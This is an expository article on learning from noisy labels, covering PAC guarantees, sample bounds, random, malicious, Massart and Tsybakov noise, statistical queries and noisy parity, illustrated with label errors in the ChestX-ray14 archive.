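# Learning from noisy real-world data: heuristic methods and formal guarantees of robustness

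## What a guarantee of robustness says

In supervised learning, a program uses cases with recorded answers to produce a rule for answering new cases. Some of the recorded answers are usually wrong, and some of the cases are damaged or incomplete. A learning method is robust to such faults if they do only limited harm to the rule it produces. A guarantee of robustness is a theorem that states how large the harm can be for every dataset that meets stated conditions. Most methods in daily use have no such theorem, and their users expect them to work on new datasets because they worked on earlier ones.

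### One archive of chest X-rays

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released ChestX-ray8, a set of 108,948 frontal chest X-rays of 32,717 patients from the archive of the US National Institutes of Health, with labels for eight diseases. Crowd workers cannot read X-rays, so the team used software to extract the labels from radiologists' existing reports. The software picked out every mention of a disease, then applied hand-written grammatical rules to discard diseases that the report ruled out, as in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion". Later that year the collection grew to 112,120 images and 14 diseases and was renamed ChestX-ray14.

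Many of the labels are wrong. The radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, checked 50 images from each class by eye, accepting the label whenever the image was consistent with it. Of the images labelled "emphysema", a disease that destroys lung tissue, 14% showed the disease. The rest showed subcutaneous emphysema, a largely unrelated condition in which air is trapped under the skin. Other archives also contain wrong labels. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report from a Boston hospital that the labelling software classified as pneumonia, although it ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

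Rafferty and Rajan also asked two radiologists to accept or reject the labels of 120 images from each of two archives. Each radiologist accepted fewer than 60% of the labels in each archive. The rate is probably higher across the full archives, because the sample held 20 images of each class, including rare and difficult diseases. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so some of the apparent label error comes from the difficulty of reading X-rays. But in one archive, at least one radiologist rejected the labels of 70 images, and the original written report supported the radiologist for 64 of them.

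The images have faults too. Wang and colleagues shrank each one from about 3000 × 2000 pixels to 1024 × 1024, in their view without losing much detail. Oakden-Rayner found that the accompanying cut from 3,000 or more grey levels to 255 had turned the heart solid white in many images, hiding whatever lay behind it. A radiologist who writes "pneumonia" may also know that the patient has a fever, which the image does not show. Some labels are deliberately imprecise. *CheXpert* (2019), a Stanford collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, marks each of 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain. In other settings, whole examples are corrupted. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists failing sensors among the causes, along with people who deliberately tamper with training data in security, finance and online platforms.

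The data can also change after training. Rafferty and Rajan trained a standard image network, ResNet50, on ChestX-ray14 and tested it on the Boston archive with its decision thresholds unchanged. Averaged over six labels, it flagged 99.9% of the images that had the label and 99.9% of those that did not. Wrong labels in the Boston archive may account for a little of this failure, but they cannot explain why the network flagged nearly every image.

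### Examples, rules and two kinds of error

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input (here, the pixels of one X-ray) and y is its label. With two possible labels, 1 could mean "pneumonia" and 0 "no pneumonia". Inputs come from a distribution D, which assigns a probability to every possible input. For ChestX-ray14, D reflects the patients, scanners and referral habits of one hospital. Nobody knows D, and the learner sees only examples whose inputs are drawn from it. In the simplest setting, every label is y = c(x), where c is the correct rule, called the target.

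The learner chooses a rule h from a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate rules fixed before the data arrive. The true error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) when x is drawn from D. Shalev-Shwartz, in *PAC learning*, writes the same quantity as the weight that D places on the set of inputs where h and c disagree, so errors on inputs that never occur don't count. The training error of h is the fraction of training examples whose label differs from h(x). The user cares about the true error but can compute only the training error.

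The obvious response is disagreement minimisation, which chooses the rule in H with the lowest training error. Most textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. Diochnos reserves "risk" for error against honest labels and uses "disagreement rate" when the labels may be faulty. The distinction is useful because a learner given bad labels can only minimise its disagreement with them, even if its designer wanted to minimise risk.

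### The PAC definition

The standard account of when low training error can be trusted descends from Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, and goes by the name of probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. In its modern form, slightly simplified:

A class H is PAC learnable if a single algorithm can learn every target c in H from independent examples drawn from any distribution D. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule whose true error is below ε. It must need at most p(1/ε, 1/δ, n, size of c) examples to do this, where p is a polynomial that stays the same for every D, c, ε and δ.

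Here n is the number of features that describe an input. The order of the clauses matters because the algorithm is fixed before the distribution is chosen. An opponent could study the algorithm and pick the hardest distribution and target available, and the guarantee would still hold. This is what "distribution-free" means. Such a guarantee is possible because the training examples and the inputs used to evaluate the result come from the same distribution D, so inputs too rare to appear in training have little effect on the evaluation.

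Valiant illustrates this with an urn that holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. The goal is to draw a sample in which the missing types together make up less than 1% of the urn's marbles. He proves that 2h(S + ln h) draws, with h = 100, are enough to succeed with probability above 99%. For ten types that is about 2,900 draws, whether the types are equally common or one of them makes up 90% of the marbles.

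The clause about targets is more restrictive. It covers every c in H and nothing outside H. If pneumonia depends on the image in a way that no rule in the class captures, the definition promises nothing. (Agnostic learning drops this condition and compares the learner with the best rule in the class instead of a perfect one.)

ε is the error that the user will tolerate. It cannot be zero, because two rules may differ only on an input too rare to appear in any sample of reasonable size. δ is the probability that the patients in the sample were so unlike the usual ones that they misled the learner. With δ = 0.05, one training set in twenty may produce a bad rule, and a user cannot tell from the definition whether theirs did.

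Valiant's original definition differs in some details. His learner received examples on which the target answers "yes", could also query an oracle, and had to return a rule that never answers "yes" wrongly. He used a single parameter h, with 1/h in place of both ε and δ, though he remarks that two separate parameters would be more precise. He also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time. Under this requirement, if secure ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute are infeasible to learn, because learning the cipher would amount to breaking it.

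### How many examples are enough

The proof is short for a finite class H when the labels are correct and the target belongs to H. At least one rule then has zero training error, and disagreement minimisation returns one that does. The danger is that a bad rule, one with true error above ε, fits all m training examples by chance.

1. A given bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and therefore fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
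2. H contains at most |H| bad rules. The probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is below |H| e^(−εm).
3. That product is at most δ as soon as m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

Suppose a clinic records 20 yes-or-no findings for each patient, and a disease is present exactly when the patient has at least one finding from some unknown subset. Each subset gives one rule, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible rules. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 20 × (13.86 + 3.00), or about 337.2. This means that, with 95% confidence, 338 patients are enough to pick a rule that errs on fewer than 5% of future patients.

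The number of patients needed is small because it grows with only the logarithm of the number of rules in the class. Adding a twenty-first finding doubles the number of rules but requires only about 14 more patients. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 brings the total to 416. Greater accuracy has a larger effect, since halving ε doubles the sample. Finding a rule with no training errors is also easy in this case. The clinic starts with all 20 findings, removes each one that occurs in a healthy patient, and uses the rest as its rule. For many other classes, finding the best-fitting rule is far harder than proving that it would perform well.

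The argument counts rules, so it does not apply to an infinite class. One such class is the halfspaces in the plane, which label points according to the side of a straight line they fall on. Most of these rules differ only trivially, so the useful count is the number of different labellings they can produce on a given set of points. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For halfspaces in the plane it is 3. Three points that do not lie on one line can take all eight labellings, but four points cannot take all sixteen. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them, and if the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. In n dimensions, the VC dimension of halfspaces is n + 1.

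Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in 1989 that, under mild regularity conditions, a fixed number of examples is enough to learn with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution if and only if the VC dimension d is finite. Their bound on that number is the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). At ε = δ = 0.05, it is 3,851 for halfspaces in the plane and about 1.35 billion for halfspaces over the 1,048,576 pixels of a ChestX-ray14 image. The ChestX-ray14 archive holds 112,120 images. Bounds this large are themselves a problem, especially for neural networks.

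### What a test set guarantees

A guarantee for a rule that already exists is much easier to obtain. It requires setting some examples aside, training without them, and counting the finished rule's errors on them. Hoeffding's inequality, which Diochnos gives in its general form, bounds the probability that an average of k independent measurements strays far from its expected value. When each example counts as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the probability that the average strays by ξ or more is at most 2e^(−2kξ²). Setting this bound to 0.05 with k = 10,000 gives ξ = 0.0136, so the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 4.3 points.

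This guarantee doesn't depend on the hypothesis class, the training method or the quality of the training data, which is why practitioners rely so heavily on test sets. But the model must be fixed before the test. Anyone who tests 100 finished models and keeps the best has to allow for 100 chances of a lucky result, which widens the margin of error on 10,000 examples to about 2 percentage points.

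The examples must also be independent, and X-rays from a hospital archive often are not. In ChestX-ray14, Oakden-Rayner counts 13,302 patients with more than one image, whose images make up 84% of the collection. Many are probably intensive-care patients whose daily images barely change. Ten thousand test images from such patients carry less information than ten thousand images from different patients, so the 1.4-point guarantee no longer follows.

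The most damaging condition here concerns the labels, because a test set measures disagreement with its own labels. A network that reproduced the "emphysema" label of ChestX-ray14 perfectly would have zero test error for that class, and the inequality would hold, but the great majority of the patients it flagged would not have emphysema. The audit behind that claim covered only 50 images and found 14% of the labels correct. The same inequality gives that figure a margin of 19 points, which still leaves at most a third of the labels correct. Oakden-Rayner describes this as silent failure, in which the network has learned the mistakes in the training labels and the test labels contain the same mistakes.

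### The two premises that real data break

The finite-class proof assumes that the labels are correct, so the target never contradicts an example. If some labels are wrong, the target contradicts them, and disagreement minimisation may reject it. A rule that detects true emphysema disagrees with most of the positive emphysema labels, while a rule that detects air under the skin agrees with them. A larger sample from the same archive would only make disagreement minimisation more certain to choose the second rule.

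Step 1 relies on the other premise, that training and use share one distribution. A bad rule can be detected because D keeps producing inputs on which it errs. A rule that errs only on inputs that D seldom produces will pass, which is the right result as long as D doesn't change. But a second hospital may see those inputs every day. Diochnos notes that the assumption of an unchanging distribution is typical in machine learning and usually crucial for rigorous results.

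A guarantee of robustness replaces one of these premises with a weaker one. It specifies a kind of fault and a limit on its amount, often a noise rate η (the probability that an example is corrupted), and gives a proven bound on how much error the fault can cause or how many additional examples it can require. A year after the original definition of PAC learning, Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* extended his algorithms so that they provably tolerate a certain rate of errors in the examples. The kind of fault specified matters a great deal. Labels flipped at random are much easier to withstand than labels that are wrong for particular kinds of patient, and software that confuses two meanings of "emphysema" does not make its errors at random.

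### Heuristic and guaranteed methods on a new dataset

A heuristic method is a learning procedure justified by past results, without a theorem that covers the data at hand. The labelling software of Wang and colleagues was a heuristic in a broad sense, since it was a set of rules with a good record. They had no correct labels for their own images, so they tested it on 2,435 reports from another collection, OpenI, which human annotators had already labelled. The software was right 90% of the time when it labelled a report with a disease or a normal chest, and 100% of the time for an enlarged heart. Oakden-Rayner could see an enlarged heart in 70% of the ChestX-ray14 images with that label. The two tests differ slightly, because the first compared labels with reports and the second compared labels with images. He suspects that most of the gap comes from the reports, which leave out findings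 that the doctors already know about. The OpenI test could not have revealed the gap, whatever its cause.

The ranking of methods can also change from one dataset to another. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on the CheXpert images and scored each by the probability that it ranks a random image with a disease above a random one without. Guessing would score 0.5. On further CheXpert images, DenseNet161 came first, with 0.848, and ConvNeXt-S last, with 0.742. On the Boston images, ConvNeXt-S came first, with 0.696, and DenseNet161 last, with 0.561, so a hospital that had chosen its network by the CheXpert ranking would have picked the worst of the seven for Boston. The first and last networks swapped places in only two of the twelve pairings of archives (the other was training on Boston and testing on ChestX-ray14), and each network had a single training run.

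A heuristic's record suggests that the method will probably do well on a new dataset if the new data resemble the old in whatever respects made it work, but the record seldom shows which respects those were. A guarantee states its conditions explicitly, and if they all hold, the bound on the error follows without any experiment. If one of them fails, the guarantee implies nothing about how well the method will do, and it may still do very well. Some of the conditions are also hard to check. For example, no computation on the X-rays and their labels alone can show how many of the labels a radiologist would reject.

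A method with a guarantee is not necessarily the better one to use. Its bound may be too weak to rule anything out, and a heuristic may outperform it on every dataset tried so far. The same algorithm can also have a guarantee in one setting and be a heuristic in another. Disagreement minimisation has a guarantee when the labels are correct and the hypothesis class is small, but it is a heuristic when applied to ChestX-ray14.

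A clean test set narrows the difference between heuristic methods and those with formal guarantees, because it bounds the error of a finished rule however the rule was produced. Labeling the test set takes expert time. For MURA, a Stanford collection of arm and hand X-rays, the test labels came from the majority vote of three radiologists on 207 cases. That many independent cases are enough to estimate an error rate to within 9.4 percentage points. The bound applies only to patients like those tested, so radiologists would have to label new cases for another hospital.

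## Random label errors

With clean records, the clinic with 20 findings could learn its rule by elimination, removing every finding that occurred in a healthy patient. One wrong label can ruin this procedure. If the records list a sick patient as healthy, the clinic removes every finding that patient has, including the ones that indicate the disease. If a tenth of all labels are wrong, about 34 of the clinic's 338 patients are mislabeled, and there may be no rule that agrees with the whole sample.

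Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out what a learner can still do under the simplest kind of error, called random classification noise. In their model, the learner sees each input x exactly as it was drawn from D, but sees the opposite label instead of the correct one with probability η. Label errors are independent across examples, and η is the same for all of them. Their illustration is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. The official sometimes misses hidden contraband, or catches an innocent traveller in whose luggage somebody else has hidden it.

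The noise rate η has to be below 1/2. At 1/2, the labels are fair coin tosses and carry no information about the target. Above 1/2, they match the opposite of the target more often than the target.

### The ranking of rules

A rule with true error R can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label is correct, which has probability R(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − R)η. (Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate because the coin ignores the input.) Adding the two cases gives

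disagreement rate = R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R.

Since 1 − 2η is positive, a rule with a lower true error always has a lower disagreement rate. The noise narrows the gaps between rules' rates without changing their order. The target, with R = 0, has the lowest possible disagreement rate, η. Diochnos points out that the noise preserves the order even when no rule in the class is correct. So with unlimited data, minimising disagreement picks the same rule from noisy labels as from clean ones.

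With limited data, though, this noise makes good and bad rules harder to tell apart, because it shrinks the gap between their disagreement rates. With clean labels, a rule with 5% error disagrees with 5% of the labels and the target rule disagrees with none. At η = 0.2 the two rates are 23% and 20%, and at η = 0.4 they are 41% and 40%.

### How many noisy examples are enough

The learner has to measure disagreement rates precisely enough that no bad rule has a lower measured rate than the target. A bad rule has true error of at least ε, so its true disagreement rate is at least ε(1 − 2η) above the target's rate of η. Let ξ = ε(1 − 2η)/2, half of that gap. If the sample gives every rule's rate to within ξ, the target's measured rate is below η + ξ and every bad rule's is above η + ξ, so disagreement minimisation cannot return a bad rule.

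Hoeffding's inequality supplies the sample size. The probability that the measured rate of one rule is off by ξ or more is at most 2e^(−2mξ²). If this is at most δ/|H| for each rule, the probability that any of the |H| measurements fails is at most δ. Solving for m gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²).

Here η_b < 1/2 is an upper bound on η that the learner knows in advance. Using η_b in place of η can only make the sample larger, so the proof still holds.

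For the clinic, with 2^20 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 39,000 patients at η_b = 0.2, 351,000 at η_b = 0.4 and 1.4 million at η_b = 0.45, compared with 338 for clean labels.

Most of that jump comes from the proof, not the noise. Setting η_b to zero in the formula still gives about 14,000 patients, because the proof requires estimating every rule's rate to a fixed precision, and the number of examples this takes grows with 1/ε². In the noise-free argument, one contradicted example was enough to eliminate a bad rule, so the number grew only with 1/ε. Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had already found a better bound that grows only linearly in 1/ε. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises it to infinite classes. For a class of VC dimension d, disagreement minimisation needs on the order of d/(ε(1/2 − η)²) examples, up to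 logarithmic factors. This bound still has the squared distance from 1/2 in its denominator, so noise near 1/2 requires a very large number of examples.

Angluin and Laird report that random classification noise does not change which classes can be learned from a finite number of examples. These are exactly the classes of finite VC dimension, whether the labels are noisy or clean.

### Estimating the noise rate

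A clinic rarely knows how many of its labels are wrong, but it can estimate an upper bound from the noisy data. The target rule disagrees with the labels at rate η, and every other rule disagrees at least as often, so the lowest disagreement rate in the class estimates η. However, the sample size needed depends on how close η is to 1/2, which the clinic does not know.

Angluin and Laird address this problem by guessing η_b. Their procedure tries 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 each time and drawing a larger sample for each guess. It stops when some rule's measured rate falls below the guess by a safety margin.

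Suppose the clinic's true noise rate is 0.2. In Diochnos's version of the procedure, the first round uses 584 patients and accepts 1/4 as the bound only if some rule disagrees with fewer than 12.5% of the labels. Probably none does, because the best rule's disagreement rate is near 20%. The second round uses 2,425 patients and accepts 3/8 if some rule disagrees with fewer than 31.25%, and the target rule almost certainly does. The resulting bound, η_b = 0.375, is valid but loose, and it raises the training sample from 39,000 to about 225,000. Diochnos proves that, when the procedure succeeds, 1/2 − η_b is at least a quarter of 1/2 − η, so a loose bound can multiply the sample by at most 16.

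All this assumes that the target belongs to the class. If even the best rule in the class makes mistakes, the lowest disagreement rate combines those mistakes with the noise and overstates η. If the lowest rate is 20%, a fifth of the labels may be wrong, or the labels may be perfect and the class too simple.

### Error measured on noisy test labels

The same formula applies to a test set whose labels have random errors. At η = 0.1, a model with a true error of 2% has a measured error of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 11.6%. The measured error is 10% for a perfect model and 13.2% for a model with a true error of 4%. The models are still ranked correctly, so noisy test labels can be used to choose between them, but the absolute figures are badly misleading. The model with 4% true error makes twice as many mistakes as the one with 2%, but its measured error is only about 14% higher.

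Anyone who knows η can undo the distortion, since R = (measured rate − η)/(1 − 2η), but the correction magnifies the sampling error. On 10,000 independent test examples, the margin of 1.4 points becomes 1.7 points at η = 0.1 and 6.8 points at η = 0.4. Mistakes about η matter even more for good models. If the measured rate is 11.6%, a user who believes η is 0.09 will compute a true error of 3.2%, and one who believes it is 0.11 will compute 0.8%.

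The formula also implies that no model's expected disagreement can be below η under random classification noise. If a model's disagreement rate is well below the known rate of label errors, the model must be reproducing some of those errors, which is possible only if they follow a pattern. This happens in Oakden-Rayner's silent failure, where a network learns the same mistakes that fill the test labels, so the correction above doesn't apply there.

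### An adversary who may decline to flip

Real mistakes often have causes, so the assumption that errors are random may be unrealistic. One way to test how much the proof depends on randomness is to give an adversary some control over the errors. In malicious classification noise, each example is still selected with probability η, but an adversary then decides whether to flip its label. The adversary can base that decision on the example itself and on everything that has happened so far in the sample.

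The adversary could flip labels only for patients over 70, or only for patients on whom two rules disagree. The errors need no longer be independent, and the formula for the disagreement rate fails. *Four types of noise in data for PAC learning* (Sloan, 1995) compares several models of noise and proves that disagreement minimisation still succeeds with the same number of examples as before.

The proof, as Diochnos presents it, starts from a sample in which every head led to a flip. This is an ordinary sample with random noise, and if it is large enough, the target very probably has fewer disagreements with it than any bad rule. If the adversary then takes back one flip, the target loses one disagreement, because it agrees with every correct label. A bad rule also loses one if it was right about that patient, but gains one if it was wrong. The target's lead therefore stays the same or grows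 by two, so taking back any number of flips, in any pattern, can never put a bad rule ahead.

Diochnos calls the name "malicious" something of a paradox, since a malicious sample generally contains fewer wrong labels than a random one at the same η. The adversary is weak because chance decides which examples it can corrupt. An attacker who could choose them would need far fewer errors. Diochnos gives the example of rules that depend only on how many of n features are present, where disagreement minimisation takes the majority label for each count. The attacker selects some counts that together cover slightly more than a fraction ε of the inputs and flips just over half of the labels at each, so the learned rule is wrong on all of those inputs. For uniformly distributed inputs, large n and a large sample, this requires changing slightly more than a fraction ε/2 of the labels. At ε = 0.05,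 that is little more than 2.5% of the labels, whereas learning still succeeds with random errors in 20% or 40% of them.

### The cost of finding the best rule

The bounds so far give the number of examples needed, but not the time needed to find the rule with the fewest disagreements. With 20 findings, the clinic has about a million rules, and a computer can try each one on 39,000 patients. With 100 findings, about 162,000 patients would be enough, but there would be about 10^30 rules, which is too many to try.

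Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard even for monotone conjunctions, a very simple class. A monotone conjunction outputs "yes" when every feature in some chosen subset is present. (The clinic's rules are of this kind if "yes" means healthy and each feature is the absence of a finding.) No algorithm can therefore solve this problem in polynomial time on every dataset unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

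The proof turns a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a dataset. The problem is to decide whether a network of n points has a set of at most k points that touches every link. The dataset has one feature for each point, and its examples are as follows:

- For each point, one positive example in which every feature is present except that point's own.
- For each link, n + 1 copies of a negative example in which every feature is present except those of its two ends.

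A conjunction with at most k disagreements must classify every link correctly, because misclassifying one would add n + 1 disagreements and k is at most n. So it must include the feature of at least one end of every link, which makes its features a cover. Each feature it includes causes exactly one disagreement, with the positive example of that feature's point. The minimum number of disagreements therefore equals the size of the smallest cover, and an efficient way to minimise disagreements would also solve vertex cover.

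The datasets in this proof are artificial, and their labels were not made by randomly flipping a conjunction's answers. The result therefore doesn't rule out a method that learns from random noise without finding the best-fitting rule, and Angluin and Laird give one. In the clinic example, their method repairs the elimination procedure by using rates instead of single patients. For each finding, the method computes the fraction of patients with that finding who are labeled "healthy". If the finding belongs to the true rule, all patients who have it are sick, and the fraction is close to η. If a share q of them are really healthy, the fraction is close to η + (1 − 2η)q. With η = 0.2, if half of the patients with a cough are really healthy, the fraction for cough is about 50%, compared with about 20% for a finding in the true rule.

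The clinic removes the findings whose fraction is clearly above η and keeps the others. It can keep or remove findings too rare to test, since they seldom affect the answer. This takes one test for each finding instead of one for each rule. The resulting rule may not have the fewest disagreements with the sample, but with high probability its true error is below ε. Angluin and Laird prove this for k-CNF formulas, a wider class in which each condition may itself be an "or" of up to k simpler ones. Their method also estimates η from the same fractions.

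### Statistical queries

The repaired procedure tolerates noise because it never relies on a single example. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) turned this observation into a general method. In its statistical query model, the learner can only query the probability that a labelled example has some property, such as "the patient has a fever and is sick", and never sees the examples themselves. Each answer is correct to within a tolerance α. An efficient learner may make only polynomially many queries, each easy to evaluate, and α may not be extremely small.

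A clean sample is enough to answer such questions. Kearns proved that a sample with random label noise is also enough, so any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is efficiently learnable at every noise rate below 1/2. He splits the inputs into two groups according to the question.

1. For some inputs the label makes no difference. A patient without a fever doesn't have the property "has a fever and is sick", whatever the label. Noise cannot affect these cases.
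2. For the remaining inputs, changing the label always changes the answer. Among them, a property with true rate P appears at rate η + (1 − 2η)P, by the same reasoning as for disagreements.
3. The learner measures the noisy rate and solves for P.

Suppose that 30% of patients have a fever and 20.4% have both a fever and the label "sick". Then 68% of patients with a fever are labeled "sick". If η = 0.2, the true rate is (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 80%, so 24% of all patients have a fever and are sick. If η is unknown, Kearns's method tries a series of closely spaced values, runs the learner with each, and keeps the rule that agrees best with the noisy labels. Noisy labels can be used to choose the rule because the noise preserves the ranking of rules by accuracy.

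Kearns found that practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable from clean data could also be learned from statistical queries, though some algorithms had to be redesigned. For example, one standard way to learn a box in n-dimensional space is to take the smallest box around the positive examples, but a single distant example wrongly labeled positive can make that box enormous. The redesigned algorithm divides each axis into intervals and places each side of the box at the first interval where positive labels are common enough to be significant.

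Rebuilding an algorithm to tolerate noise can increase the amount of data it needs. For conjunctions in which only k of many features matter, Kearns's noise-tolerant method needs a sample that grows with k³, whereas the original method for clean data needs one that grows with k. *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries* (Jackson, 2001) later showed that algorithms derived from statistical queries are not always the most efficient possible.

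### Noisy parity

Parity is the notable exception in Kearns's survey. A parity rule outputs "yes" when an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of the input are 1. It is easy to learn from clean data because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 about which bits belong to the subset. With enough equations, Gaussian elimination recovers the subset.

Elimination adds equations together, so when labels are noisy, it also adds their errors. At η = 0.1, the sum of 20 equations has the correct right-hand side only 50.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

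Statistical queries don't help either. When all inputs are equally likely, any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of them, so a rule with nearly the right subset predicts no better than one with a completely wrong subset. Kearns proved that the answer to any single query is almost the same for nearly all parity rules on n bits, with a variance of at most 1/2^(n+2). An efficient learner could therefore get the same answer to every query for the great majority of targets, and be unable to tell them apart. This result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

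Nobody knows whether some other kind of algorithm could learn noisy parity efficiently. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, report that none is known, and cryptographers build systems on the conjecture that none exists. The obstacle is computing time, not lack of information. There are 2^20 parity rules on 20 bits, so the clinic's figure of 39,000 examples at η_b = 0.2 still applies, and a computer can try every rule. For several hundred bits, the necessary sample is still modest, but no known method can find the rule in a reasonable time.

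Blum, Kalai and Wasserman also found a class that is efficiently learnable with random noise but not from statistical queries, so Kearns's method does not work for every class that can be learned efficiently with such noise. Jackson notes that they proved this only for a constant noise rate, which left open whether statistical queries are enough to learn every class for which some algorithm stays efficient as η approaches 1/2.

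### Errors that ignore the input

Random classification noise has a constant rate, but real error rates change. A scanner or a database may work perfectly for months and then produce a burst of bad labels. Kearns showed that such changes do no serious harm as long as the average rate stays below a bound under 1/2 and the sequence of rates is fixed before the inputs arrive. Within those limits, the rate may vary in any way from one example to the next, and may even be 0 or 1. The learner shuffles the sample to spread out the bursts, then proceeds as before.

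He could not relax the requirement that errors be independent of the input. In step 2 of his method, the learner can solve for P only if η is the same for every patient with a fever. Sloan's theorem allows some dependence on the input, but each patient's chance of a wrong label still cannot exceed η. The theorem also concerns the number of examples and provides no efficient algorithm.

Without that ceiling, even the ranking of rules can be wrong. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, which have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and are both correctly labelled "yes". The observed label is wrong 60% of the time for a and 48% of the time for b, so fewer than half of all labels are wrong. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The rule that answers "no" on a and "yes" on b disagrees with only 47.2%, so disagreement minimisation ranks it above the correct rule.

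The model is a good fit for the errors of a clerk who mistypes one label in twenty, regardless of the patient, but not for those of the software that confused two meanings of "emphysema."

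## Label errors that depend on the example

An annotator checking X-rays for pneumonia may be nearly always right when the lungs are clear or full of dense white patches, but close to guessing when the only sign is a faint shadow. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) describes the same pattern in crowdsourced labels, where annotators tend to agree on typical cases and label ambiguous ones almost at random. A single noise rate can't describe such errors, so each input x needs its own flip probability η(x), which the learner doesn't know.

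### Two limits on the flip rate

Angluin and Laird's example with two inputs showed why η(x) needs some limit. The simplest limit is a ceiling. Under Massart noise,

η(x) ≤ η_b < 1/2 for every input x.

Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, write this condition as |2P(y = 1 | x) − 1| ≥ h, where h = 1 − 2η_b. Random classification noise is the special case in which every input has the same error rate. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Misspecification*, give the condition a crowdsourcing interpretation, in which an agency distributes examples at random among its annotators. A fraction η_b of the annotators are prejudiced or hostile and may answer as they like. These annotators cannot choose which examples they receive, so no example has a wrong label with probability above η_b. This is almost the same as the model in which an adversary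 may decline to flip a label.

The X-ray annotator meets the Massart condition with η_b = 0.3 if she is right at least 70% of the time on even the faintest shadow. If her accuracy on the faintest shadows falls to that of a coin toss, no ceiling below 1/2 will do. Tsybakov noise allows for this, provided that such inputs are rare:

Pr[η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t] ≤ A t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1/2,

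with constants A > 0 and 0 < α < 1. Suppose a severity score x is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, the patient is ill when x is above 0, and the annotator's flip rate is 1/2 − |x|. The share of patients with a flip rate within t of 1/2 is then 2t, so the condition holds with A = 2 and α = 1/2.

Neither condition covers the "emphysema" labels of ChestX-ray14. If the labelling software usually marks patients with air under the skin as having emphysema, the flip rate for those patients is above 1/2.

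### Why the noise costs little data

Let R be the true error of some rule. On inputs where the rule is right, it disagrees with the labels exactly as often as the target does. On inputs where it is wrong, it disagrees with probability 1 − η(x) and the target with probability η(x), so the rule does worse by 1 − 2η(x), which is at least 1 − 2η_b. Averaging over all inputs gives

disagreement rate ≥ OPT + (1 − 2η_b)R.

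OPT is the target's disagreement rate, which equals the average of η(x). Balcan and Haghtalab (2020), in *Noise in Classification*, call this inequality the key property of such noise. It ensures that the target still has the lowest disagreement rate, but it doesn't preserve the order of the other rules, whereas random noise does. A rule that errs on 5% of inputs, all with clean labels, disagrees with the labels 5 points more often than the target. A rule that errs on 10% of inputs, all with a flip rate of 0.3, disagrees only 4 points more often, so it looks better despite making twice as many mistakes.

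Because a rule's expected disagreement with the labels still rises at least in proportion to how often the rule is wrong, disagreement minimisation needs few extra examples. Massart and Nédélec proved that, with m examples and a class of VC dimension d, its expected disagreement rate exceeds OPT by about d/(m(1 − 2η_b)), up to a logarithmic factor, and that no other method can improve on this excess by more than that factor. With no condition on the noise, the excess can be as large as about √(d/m). At η_b = 0.3, getting within one percentage point of OPT takes on the order of 250d examples instead of 10,000d, leaving out constants and logarithms.

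Under Tsybakov noise, a small true error adds less disagreement with the noisy labels than under Massart noise. In the severity example, a learner who puts the cut-off at r instead of 0 has a true error of r but adds only r² to the disagreement. A true error of 10% therefore adds one percentage point of disagreement, compared with at least four under Massart noise with η_b = 0.3. The number of examples needed lies between the two cases above.

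### Why the noise is hard to compute with

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take too long, as the vertex-cover proof showed for conjunctions. In the 1990s, Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala found a polynomial-time algorithm that avoids this problem for halfspaces with random classification noise. Nobody had a comparable algorithm for Massart noise until 2019. Sloan had asked for one in 1988 for disjunctions, a simpler class that includes the clinic's "at least one of these findings" rules. Even reaching 49% error with 1% Massart noise was an open problem.

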